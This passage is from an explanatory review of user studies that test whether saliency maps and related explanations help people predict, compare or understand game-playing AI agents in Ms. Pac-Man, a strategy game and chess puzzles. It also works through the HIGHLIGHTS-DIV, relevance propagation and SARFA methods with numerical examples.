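The students' written reasons make the second possibility more likely. Some predicted the agent's move by imagining the explanation that would follow it, such as which attack would produce the tallest bars. Over the 14 decisions, students with only reward bars did this 3.5 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for those with both explanations and once for those with only saliency maps. Students with both mostly anticipated the reward bars, which were the sole subject of 91% of the explanations they imagined.

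Students with only saliency maps also gave similar reasons to those with no explanation. They cited the current state of the game 11.2 times on average, compared with 11.6. These counts could miss some of the maps' influence, since a student who mentioned a fort's size and health may have learned from the maps that they mattered. But at least one student in this group learned very little from the maps and concluded that the agent was "rogue and insane".

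Reward bars may be easier than saliency maps to apply to a new game map because they suggest a procedure, which is to estimate the rewards from each attack and pick the largest total. A saliency map shows which attributes mattered in the previous decision but not how they combine, so the student has to guess. Still, anticipating the bars didn't reliably lead to correct predictions.

An explanation could also do harm without overloading people. At point 6, a student who had seen both explanations predicted the wrong target, partly because they thought the agent attacks healthier enemies. A student without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health. When the researchers scored the descriptions, they rewarded the first student's rule, but they would have deducted points for the second student's as a general description of the agent. This is only one pair of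 students, but it suggests how someone could describe an agent better and predict it worse, perhaps by learning what it usually does and applying that to an exception.

### Maps shown before the move

Iyer and colleagues showed people saliency maps before asking for a prediction, which should make the task easier. Their 40 participants, recruited at the University of Pittsburgh, watched clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and looked at the object saliency maps described earlier, which shade each object by how much it raises or lowers the expected reward.

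One task tested whether people could connect the maps with the game at all. Participants watched a five-second clip, looked at three maps and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The non-matching maps came from another clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second, so some practice seems to help. Their combined votes separated the matching clips from the others much better than individual participants did, but a person trying to understand an agent usually has only their own judgement.

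In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before an important turn. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the three corresponding saliency maps. Over ten clips, participants with maps predicted the agent's direction correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those with screenshots. Given the spread of scores, this difference is uncertain by about 7 points either way. This rules out a large benefit from the maps on these clips, but not a modest one.

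The maps replaced the screenshots rather than overlaying them, so they didn't show the maze walls or make clear what each object was. Iyer and colleagues interpret the equal scores as evidence that the two kinds of image hold different but equally useful information. Alternatively, everyone may have relied on the clip, and neither kind of image made much difference. A group that saw only the clip would have helped distinguish these explanations. The researchers suspect that participants needed more training with the maps.

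As in the strategy game, the results depended heavily on the situation. Participants predicted better with screenshots on one clip (p = 0.027) and with maps on two others (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025). None of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten clips, but the effect of the maps varied significantly across clips (p = 0.005).

In one of the two clips where participants did better with maps, Ms. Pac-Man is moving down and can either turn left towards a cherry or carry on towards some pellets. Of the participants with screenshots, 75% predicted that she would turn left, and nearly all of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, 60% correctly predicted that she would carry on down, where the maps shaded the pellets dark. The maps seem to have corrected the assumption that the agent would pursue the same things as a human player,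 and they might be useful for this more generally.

The participants had an advantage over the students in the strategy game because the last of their three maps showed the moment of decision and presumably explained the Q-value of the move they had to predict. Perhaps people can sometimes predict a move from a map of it, even if maps of earlier moves teach them little about the agent. But the participants averaged 58%, so they couldn't do it consistently. Guessing would have been right more than a quarter of the time, because walls often ruled out some directions.

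Iyer and colleagues suggest testing maps in situations where people's intuitions about the game fail. Points 4, 7, 10 and 12 in Anderson and colleagues' study were such situations, and students with only saliency maps did no better than guessing at those points.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies add little direct evidence. The closest, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), asked 81 people to predict an agent's route past obstacles on a grid. One group saw a heat map that coloured each square by the agent's estimate of future reward from there. This was not a saliency map, which would show what the agent's output depended on.

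Such a heat map should make prediction easier than a saliency map does, since the agent will tend to head for squares with higher values. Even so, only 12 of the 19 people who saw it got both predictions right (63%), compared with 11 of the 20 who had no explanation (55%). Of the 21 people given a short written explanation of the risks and rewards along each route, 18 got both right (86%). Seven of the 19 people with the heat map described it as not useful.

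Two studies measured prediction, but neither can show whether saliency maps help. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked people what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. It compared a causal model of the agent with a control group that could look up SHAP values, which score how much each feature of the game contributed to a decision, much as a saliency map does for parts of a screen. No group went without an explanation. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people inferred moves in Ms. Pac-Man from a decision tree instead of a saliency map.

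Some researchers only ask people whether the maps help. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) showed 63 people nine moves from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest, each with a saliency map made by their new method, VisionMask. More than 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. The study had no prediction task and no comparison group. According to an appendix in an earlier version, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants were asked, yes or no, whether the map's explanation was reasonable and agreed with their own understanding, so a map that confirmed a mistaken belief would count as a success.

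In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise the field's reliance on users' opinions of explanations and call for tests of what people can do with them. When Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not correlate with how often they were right.

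## Do saliency maps help people recognise an agent's strategy or pick the better agent?

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent may not need to predict each of its moves, only to know what it generally tries to do and whether it plays better than the alternatives. Two experiments with Ms. Pac-Man tested whether saliency maps help with this. In one, people understood the agents better when an algorithm picked informative video clips, and adding maps to the clips made little difference. In the other, people did no better than guessing when they tried to identify an agent's goal from a single map.

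### Three agents and four kinds of video

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. In the game, the player steers through a maze, eating pills worth 10 points each and avoiding ghosts. A power pill is worth 50 points and turns the ghosts blue for a short time. Eating the blue ghosts one after another earns 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The "regular" agent learned from the game's score. The "power pill" agent received a reward only for eating power pills. The "fear-ghosts" agent learned from the score but received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

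The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played the game, passed a quiz on its rules and then watched a strategy summary of each agent, a short video of selected moments from its play. Each summary showed five moments from a 10,000-step recording, with ten steps of play before and after each moment. Each clip lasted about three seconds. The researchers blacked out the game score.

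The study had four groups of 33 or 34 participants each. Two groups saw clips of random moments, and two saw clips of moments picked by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Within each pair, one group saw plain clips and the other saw clips with a saliency map overlaid in green.

All the groups did the same two tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy in their own words and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. In the second, they watched pairs of agents and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice, which earned a 10-cent bonus, was the agent with the higher average score in the recordings.

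### How HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picks moments

Much of a game of Ms. Pac-Man reveals little about the agent, which may simply be following a corridor. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, looks for moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. Its original measure of a state's importance was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. Huber and colleagues found that this worked poorly for the Atari game, which has nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be an arbitrary number that the agent had never learned properly. They used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead:

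importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a).

If a ghost is closing in at a junction and the agent's Q-values are 60 for going up and 25 for the next best action, the importance is the difference, 35. In a quiet corridor where the top two values are 42 and 41, the importance is 1, so the moment is unlikely to be included in the summary. The new measure has its own weakness. If "up" and "up-left" both take Ms. Pac-Man away from the ghost, the agent might value each at 60, and this dangerous moment would have an importance of zero.

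"DIV" stands for diversity. The algorithm goes through the recorded states from most to least important and skips any that look too much like one already in the summary, because otherwise all five clips might show nearly the same moment. It counts two states as too similar if their raw pixel values are closer together than those of about 97% of randomly chosen pairs.

### How the maps pass a score back to the pixels

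The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method treats the Q-value of the action being explained as the output neuron's "relevance" and divides it among the neurons that feed into that neuron. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. It doesn't take derivatives or alter the image.

A common version of the method, the z⁺-rule, divides relevance in proportion to each input's positive contribution. If aⱼ is the activity of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, the relevance of neuron j is

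Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × zⱼₖ / (z₁ₖ + z₂ₖ + …), where zⱼₖ = max(0, aⱼwⱼₖ).

For example, suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and four inputs that contribute 6, 3, 1 and −2. The inputs receive relevance values of 6, 3, 1 and 0. No relevance is lost, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original Q-value.

The z⁺-rule highlighted nearly every object in the maze when applied to a Pac-Man agent. Huber and colleagues wanted maps that viewers could understand quickly, so they used a variant they had developed earlier, the argmax rule. It gives all of a neuron's relevance to the input that contributes most. In the example, the first input would receive 10 and the others nothing. They used this rule between the network's convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and kept the z⁺-rule for the remaining layers, including the last step back to the pixels. The resulting maps concentrate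 on the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

This makes the maps easier to read, but an input that contributes 5.9 gets no relevance if another contributes 6. The maps also divide up the whole Q-value, not just the advantage of the chosen action. The researchers' own checks showed that the maps barely distinguish between actions (discussed in a later section).

### Good clips helped more than maps

The table shows the average results. Participants gained points for choosing objects that mattered to an agent and lost points for choosing others. The scores are totals for the three agents. In the second task, guessing would be right half the time.

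| Task | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Selected moments | Selected moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing important objects | 1.5 points | 0.73 points | 2.5 points | 2.55 points |
| Picking the better agent | 54% correct | 65% correct | 70% correct | 71% correct |

Selecting the moments helped people choose the important objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also helped them pick the better agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014), but with maps the difference between 65% and 71% was not significant (p = 0.18).

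Adding maps did not significantly improve people's choice of objects, with p = 0.965 for random moments and p = 0.514 for selected ones. These p-values are from one-sided tests for an improvement only. The value of 0.514 means that maps made hardly any difference in either direction for selected moments. The value of 0.965 means that scores for random moments were well below what one would expect if maps had no effect. A two-sided test of that drop, from 1.5 to 0.73, would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is some evidence that maps on random clips made people worse at choosing the important objects. The drop also helps explain the p-value of 0.00003, because that test compared the group with selected moments and maps with an unusually low-scoring group.

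The maps had two possible benefits, which Huber and colleagues call marginally significant. People who saw random moments picked the better agent 65% of the time with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). People who saw selected moments described the agents' strategies better with maps, averaging 2.13 points compared with 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, to 0.12 and 0.18. The researchers made nine comparisons between groups with and without maps, including ratings of satisfaction, so they could expect about one p-value below 0.1 even if the maps had no effect.

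Huber and colleagues point out that the gain in descriptions resembles the one in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, where the p-value for saliency maps was 0.086. That value was two-sided, so it is somewhat stronger evidence than the one-sided 0.088 here.

### A point for repeating the map

The scoring of the descriptions is another reason for caution. An independent coder sorted participants' statements into groups, such as "avoid ghosts" or "eat blue ghosts". Participants gained a point for each group that fitted the agent's strategy and lost one for each that contradicted it. For all three agents, saying that the agent focused on Pac-Man or the area around her counted as correct. According to the researchers, this was the main point people with maps added to their descriptions.

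The maps mostly highlight the same area. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the correct answers in advance, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet establish how an agent actually reasons. A participant could therefore earn the point by repeating what the map highlighted, whether or not the map was faithful. The higher scores show that some people noticed and described the green area, which doesn't establish that they understood the agent.

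Knowing that an agent focuses on the area around Ms. Pac-Man would also do little to reveal its strategy, since all three agents focused there. People who saw selected moments were better at identifying what made each agent different, such as whether it pursued power pills or blue ghosts. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!", a goal that was visible from the behaviour in the clips without any highlighting.

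The maps did not help people identify the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents do not attend directly to the objects they are trying to reach. That is possible, but the participants' answers can't establish it, because people might have missed the relevant highlights or ignored the maps.

### What a study of this size can rule out

A result that isn't significant can mean that the maps had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. After the researchers excluded people who hadn't watched enough of the videos, each group had about 32 people. A one-sided comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. In the strategy game, the maps improved descriptions by about 0.31 standard deviations, and a comparison in this study would detect an effect that small only about a third of the time.

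Among people who saw selected moments, maps changed the object score by 0.05 points, with a published confidence interval of about 0.8 points either way. The maps are therefore unlikely to have helped as much as selecting the moments did, which raised the score by a full point, but they could have helped half as much. Combining both kinds of summary gives a narrower range: the maps lowered the score by an average of about 0.4 points, with plausible values from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.2. It is fairly safe to conclude that these maps were not much use for choosing the important objects.

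The results for picking the better agent are much less certain. With random moments, the maps raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, give or take 14, so the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a gain larger than the 16 points from selecting the moments. With selected moments, the maps raised accuracy by 1 point, give or take 14. Together, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16. A useful benefit is still possible, and a study with several hundred people could show whether there is one.

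### Viewers ignored the maps or misread them

Participants explained each answer in writing, and most explanations in every group referred to how the agent played. In the first task, fewer than one in three explanations from people with maps mentioned the green highlighting. Even fewer did in the second, the task where maps seemed to help people who saw random moments. People can use a cue without mentioning it, but the low number makes it harder to credit the maps with that improvement.

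The maps also didn't make people more satisfied. For the first task, the average satisfaction rating on a five-point scale was 3.52 for selected moments with maps and 3.63 for selected moments without them. Selecting the moments raised satisfaction significantly. One participant who saw the maps wrote that "the green highlights didn't seem to help much".

Some participants had trouble following the maps in a moving video. The agent made 7.5 decisions per second, and each one produced a new map. Huber and colleagues blended each map into the next to reduce flicker, and participants could pause the video, but one still said that the green area needed to be "bigger or more prominent". Viewers had to follow Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts and the highlighting within a three-second clip. No group saw still maps, so we can't tell from this study how much the movement mattered. Movement is unlikely to be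 the whole problem, because the still maps in the two prediction studies didn't clearly help either.

Other participants could see the highlighting but didn't know how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many areas, which they took to mean that it was considering more information. The researchers thought the attention was spread out because the agent had not yet learned which information was important. A participant in the main study wondered whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around more or one that focused on a small area.

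People cannot reliably judge an agent's skill by how much of the screen its saliency map covers, because the coverage depends on the method as well as the agent. For the same agent and screen, the z⁺-rule produced a map covering nearly every object in the maze, while the argmax rule produced a compact one.

Huber and colleagues suspect that viewers also struggled to connect the highlights with the agent's long-term behaviour, which maps of image classifiers don't require. Training might help. Seventeen participants in the second task had taken an AI course or done AI research. The eight of them who had maps were right in 19 of 24 choices, and the five who saw selected moments without maps were right in 8 of 15. The researchers take this as a hint that saliency maps may suit debugging better than everyday use. However, they had not planned the comparison and did not test it, and a few different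 answers could remove the gap.

The researchers planned to show a strategy summary first and add a saliency map, with text explaining how to read it, only when the user asks for one. A follow-up study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), instead combined the selected moments with reward bars.

### Identifying an agent's goal

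Towers and colleagues tested strategy recognition more directly in 2025. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills (also called power pills) and blue ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

Few studies have compared several ways of explaining agents by how accurately the same people performed a task with each. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent ones, and only one of them, by Towers and colleagues, included a saliency map.

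The saliency map came from SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed to mark only what matters for the chosen action. The other three explanations were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training; a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, given in words and a chart; and a sentence describing its next action. The researchers recruited 100 participants online, and each answered four questions with every kind of explanation. Participants also rated each kind from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the agent's goal and how easy it made the goal to identify.

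| Explanation | Correct goal (25% by guessing) | Understanding | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

This study collected 400 answers for each kind of explanation, so its result is more precise than that of the 2021 Pac-Man study. Accuracy with saliency maps has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the maps are unlikely to have raised it more than a couple of points above chance. Thirty-three participants got all four saliency questions wrong, compared with about 32 expected if everyone had guessed.

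Guessing is a fair baseline because the game screens alone gave no clue to an agent's goal. The researchers took 20 screens, five from each agent's play, and produced explanations of what all four agents would do on each one. One drawback is that three-quarters of the maps showed an agent's response to a screen from another agent's game. An agent trained to survive might rarely encounter the situations that an agent trying to die gets into, and its map might be less typical there.

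For all four goals, the most common answer among people with saliency maps was wrong. Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people consistently misinterpret the maps, because the features people think matter for a goal differ from those that matter in the network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if people were guessing, the most common answer would still be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

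A simpler explanation is that different goals can make the same objects important. An agent has to keep track of the ghosts whether its goal is to survive, to hunt them or to be caught by them, so a bright ghost on the map is consistent with all three goals. To tell them apart, a viewer needs to know whether the agent will move towards the ghost or away from it, which the video from training could show.

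With the video, participants correctly identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69% of the time. They identified the agent that ate dots only about 41% of the time, often mistaking it for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. Most of the reward forecast's advantage over guessing came from the agent trying to lose a life. This was the only agent with negative rewards, and people identified it correctly about half the time.

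Some weaknesses in the study may have lowered all the scores. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers did not check whether people were still paying attention later in the survey. But the same people did much better with the video, so confusion and inattention can't fully explain their results with the maps.

People were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers they gave with saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were right. With the video, they were confident or very confident in 271 answers, and 57% of those were right.

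The table also shows that participants' ratings did not always match their accuracy. They rated the description of the agent's next action almost as highly for understanding as the video, although their accuracy was 24 points lower with the description. They also rated the saliency map higher than the reward forecast for both understanding and ease, even though they identified more goals correctly with the forecast.

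## Do saliency maps help chess players find the right move?

SARFA produced one of the most favourable results for saliency maps in a study of chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues found that players solved 72% of the puzzles with a SARFA map and 57% with no map. This task was very different from the Ms. Pac-Man one, in which people with SARFA maps could only guess at the agents' goals. The chess players had to find the best move, and the researchers had computed the map from that same move.

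### A queen with no part in the plan

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA because earlier maps highlighted the wrong chess pieces. In their main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook and queen at once. A white knight protects the bishop there. White's queen has no part in this plan, but removing it lowers the value of all of White's moves because it is White's strongest piece. Object saliency therefore marks the queen as important, just as it would mark the distant cherry in Ms. Pac-Man.

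The example also contains a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive. The value of the move to b6 stays the same, but methods that add up the changes over all moves, such as the blur method, highlight the pawn. Puri and colleagues wanted a map that left out both the queen and the pawn.

### How SARFA scores a piece

SARFA removes one piece at a time and asks the program for the Q-values of all the moves that are legal both with and without that piece. Write s for the original position, s′ for the position without the piece, and â for the move the program played. The first step uses the softmax function to give each move a share:

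P(s, â) = e^Q(s, â) / Σₐ e^Q(s, a).

The drop in the played move's share is Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp is zero.

The second step concerns the other moves. It leaves out â, applies the softmax to the remaining moves, and compares their shares before and after the removal. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the shares are p₁, p₂, … before the removal and p′₁, p′₂, … after it, then

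D = Σᵢ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / pᵢ) and K = 1 / (1 + D).

K is 1 if the other moves keep their shares, and it approaches 0 as those shares change more. The piece's saliency is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose there are three legal moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the program plays the first. Its share is 67%. The table shows the effects of three different removals.

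| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three moves lose 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the played move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Only the second move gains 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 |

The first row is like the white queen, and SARFA correctly ignores it. The second is like the knight that protects the bishop, and it gets a high score. The third is like the black pawn, which SARFA is supposed to discount, but its score is almost as high as the knight's. Object saliency handles this case better because the value of the played move hasn't changed.

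The discount is small because the second move already had a 73% share among the unplayed moves, so raising it to 95% doesn't change the distribution much. If the second move's Q-value rose to 5 instead of 3, the SARFA score would increase to 0.69, higher than the knight's. The discount is stronger when removing a piece makes one move stand out from many similar ones. With 30 other moves of equal value, K could fall to about 0.23, and S could then be at most 0.37.

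SARFA can also miss an important piece when the played move is far better than the rest, as it usually is in a puzzle. If three moves have Q-values of 10, 1 and 0, and removing a piece lowers the best move's Q-value to 6, that move loses 40% of its value. But its softmax probability stays above 99%, so the piece scores only about 0.02.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring pieces one at a time doesn't capture how they work together. If two rooks guard a square and either would be enough, removing one may change nothing, so the map highlights neither. The method also can't mark an empty square, although a move often works because a line is open.

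### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

In the study, 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player, tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map made by one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
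| Blur-style method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA improved players' accuracy by 16 percentage points and made them about ten seconds faster. The other two maps lowered accuracy, the blur-style map by 16 points and object saliency by 32.

Puri and colleagues don't report significance tests or the number of answers for each kind of map. If every player attempted every puzzle and the conditions were evenly split, each percentage represents about 150 answers. SARFA's gain of 16 points would then have a margin of error of about 11 points if the answers were independent. The answers weren't independent, because each player answered several questions and there were only 15 puzzles. If this doubled the variance, the margin would be about 15 points, just under the gain. The loss with object saliency would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

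The paper also contradicts itself. Its text describes object saliency as "marginally better" than no map, but its table shows that players with object saliency solved less than half as many puzzles and took 25 seconds longer. The introduction says SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced the time by 31% compared with existing methods, but neither number matches the table. The main text says the puzzles came from Chess.com, while the appendix says Lichess, another chess website. These may be harmless slips, but they make the table harder to trust, especially its surprisingly low figure for object saliency.

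If the table is right, the players clearly used the maps, unlike many participants in Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study. Players who ignored a bad map would have solved about 57% of the puzzles. Puri and colleagues observed that the blur-style maps often confused people by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the solution. Players with those maps were faster than players without maps but made more mistakes, perhaps because a highlighted piece led them to settle on a wrong move too soon.

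### A hint or an explanation?

A saliency map can be both an explanation and a hint that makes the right move easier to find in the current position. An explanation should help someone understand why the move works or, if the aim is to understand the program, why the program chose it. The number of puzzles people solve with the map on screen mainly measures its value as a hint.

SARFA maps are strong hints because SARFA computes them for the move the program chose, and in these puzzles a strong program's choice would normally be the solution. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7. The black king has to take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a white bishop covers the king's escape square. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. A player who knows that these three pieces matter has far fewer moves to consider,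 and may find the sacrifice without learning anything about how Stockfish found it.

Highlighting the correct move itself would be an even better hint. Players would solve nearly every puzzle, but the highlighting would explain nothing. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested whether people learn from this kind of help. Its 60 participants played simple chess endgames on three consecutive days. They played nine games each day, and all but one of the four groups received help in the middle three. Of the groups that received help, one saw the best move highlighted, and another also saw written reasons taken from the factors Stockfish used to score positions. The last group saw additional reasons about captures, checks and checkmates.

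In the games without help, the fourth group won significantly more often than both the group that had only seen highlighted moves and the group that had received no help. Highlighted moves alone produced no significant improvement over no help. Each group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But unlike Puri and colleagues' study, it measured what players could do after the help was gone.

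A study can find opposite results depending on whether it tests players with or without help. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics through practice puzzles. Everyone who made a wrong move was shown the recommended move. One group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers scored each attempt on its speed and the number of moves tried.

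| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People given empty explanations did significantly better during practice than those given none, but significantly worse in the test than those who had seen informative explanations. If the study had ended after the practice puzzles, the empty explanations would have looked useful. However, people who had seen informative explanations did not do significantly better in the test than those who had seen none, and the researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

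Unexpected moves by the opponent can also test a player's understanding. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 students written strategies for chess puzzles. The researchers scored each result by the player's estimated chance of winning from the final position. When the opponent played Stockfish's preferred replies, strategies written by an AI model raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.60. When the researchers instead tried three replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst, the AI-written strategies raised the average only from 0.44 to 0.51. Strategies from a chess book lost less of their benefit. The AI-written strategies seem to have guided players through the expected moves but prepared them less well for other replies.

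The puzzle study also used a different kind of program from the agents in the earlier experiments. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) write in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web page about the method, that they originally wanted to understand AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning. But for the chess experiments they used Stockfish 10, which scored positions with a hand-designed formula and searched ahead using alpha-beta pruning, a technique that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that a later version, Stockfish 18, uses a neural network to evaluate positions.

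This matters little for helping people solve puzzles, since any strong program will usually find the same solution, but it matters a great deal for understanding deep reinforcement learning agents. Puri and colleagues published some SARFA maps for a neural-network chess agent but didn't use them in the player study.

### What the experts marked

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with human judgement. They asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces important for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and kept the pieces that a majority had marked. SARFA matched these choices better than the other two methods did. Its AUC was 0.92, which means a random piece the experts had marked would get a higher score than a random unmarked piece about 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unmarked piece from each position.

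This is good evidence that SARFA finds pieces that strong players consider relevant. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), the page that describes the data, says the researchers compared the maps with "what experts actually pay attention to". This evidence doesn't show what Stockfish used to choose its moves. If a program chose the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would highlight something the experts had not marked, and its AUC would fall.

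An expert and a saliency map can also easily agree when the expert and the program both judge the position correctly. If a bishop is essential to a checkmate, an expert will mark it, and any strong program will change its evaluation when the bishop is removed. The map would look much the same whether the program reached its evaluation by searching millions of positions or by recognising a pattern.

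In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) trained a neural network to classify chess positions as no check, check or checkmate, with 99% accuracy. They compared several kinds of saliency map with explanations based on the rules of chess. For checkmate, the rule-based explanation marks every piece whose removal would end the checkmate. Maps made by blanking out one part of the input at a time had a correlation of about 0.95 with these explanations, compared with 0.47 for gradient saliency. The high correlation is almost guaranteed, because a network that classifies positions correctly will change its output when a marked piece is removed.

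For positions with no check, the same blanking method had almost no correlation with the rule-based explanation. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that the network was using other criteria. That may be true, but the rule-based explanation for these positions marks all the squares the opponent controls, many of which are empty. Blanking out an empty square changes nothing, so the method couldn't have highlighted the empty squares whatever the network was doing.

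### Newer maps, but no new tests on players

Researchers have continued to explain chess programs by removing pieces. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) removes them in many combinations, which addresses SARFA's difficulty with pieces that work together. The SHAP values divide White's estimated chance of winning among the pieces. Each piece's value is its average effect on that estimate over the possible combinations of other pieces.

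Suppose White has only a rook and a pawn besides the king. White's estimated chance of winning is 50% with neither piece, 90% with just the rook, 60% with just the pawn and 95% with both. Adding the rook raises the chance by 40 points when the pawn is absent and by 35 when it is present, so the rook receives the average, 37.5 points. The same calculation gives the pawn 7.5 points. The two values add up to the 45-point difference between having both pieces and having neither.

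The rook receives 37.5 points, but removing it from the actual position would have an effect of 35. Spinnato warns about this difference, which can be much larger on a crowded board. His method also explains the value of the position rather than the choice of a move, so a strong queen could receive a large score even if it had no part in the best move. That is reasonable for Spinnato's purpose, but Puri and colleagues' original complaint would apply again if someone used the map to explain a move.

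Spinnato suggests that the maps could help people learn chess or ignore irrelevant pieces in a puzzle, but he did not test them on players. *PVCFA*, by mrcMlnr, extends SARFA to follow the pieces through the whole expected sequence of moves. Its published summary describes no player study.

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) applied piece removal to a neural network that chooses moves from a picture of the board, without searching ahead. In one puzzle, the network correctly sacrificed a rook. When the researchers added a white bishop, the best move changed to an immediate checkmate with the queen, and the network switched to it. They then removed one piece at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the new move fell. It fell most when they removed the added bishop or a black pawn that blocked the king's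 escape. Removing either piece does stop the move from being checkmate, so in this position the network's choice depended on the right pieces.

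## Does a highlighted region show what drives the agent's choices?

Removing a piece from a chessboard usually leaves another possible position, so a change in the program's choice is fairly easy to interpret. Blurring part of an Atari screen produces an image that never occurs in the game, and researchers have often used maps made this way to explain an agent's whole strategy. In the hint-pixel experiment, researchers could check the map against a cue they had planted, but usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a plausible explanation can go unchallenged. Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing the game and recording the effect on the maps and, in one case, on the agent's play.

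### What the maps seemed to show in Pong and Breakout

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching ordinary videos, the researchers thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps, which highlighted the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent barely needs to watch them, and that it had learned a precise series of actions that beats this particular opponent.

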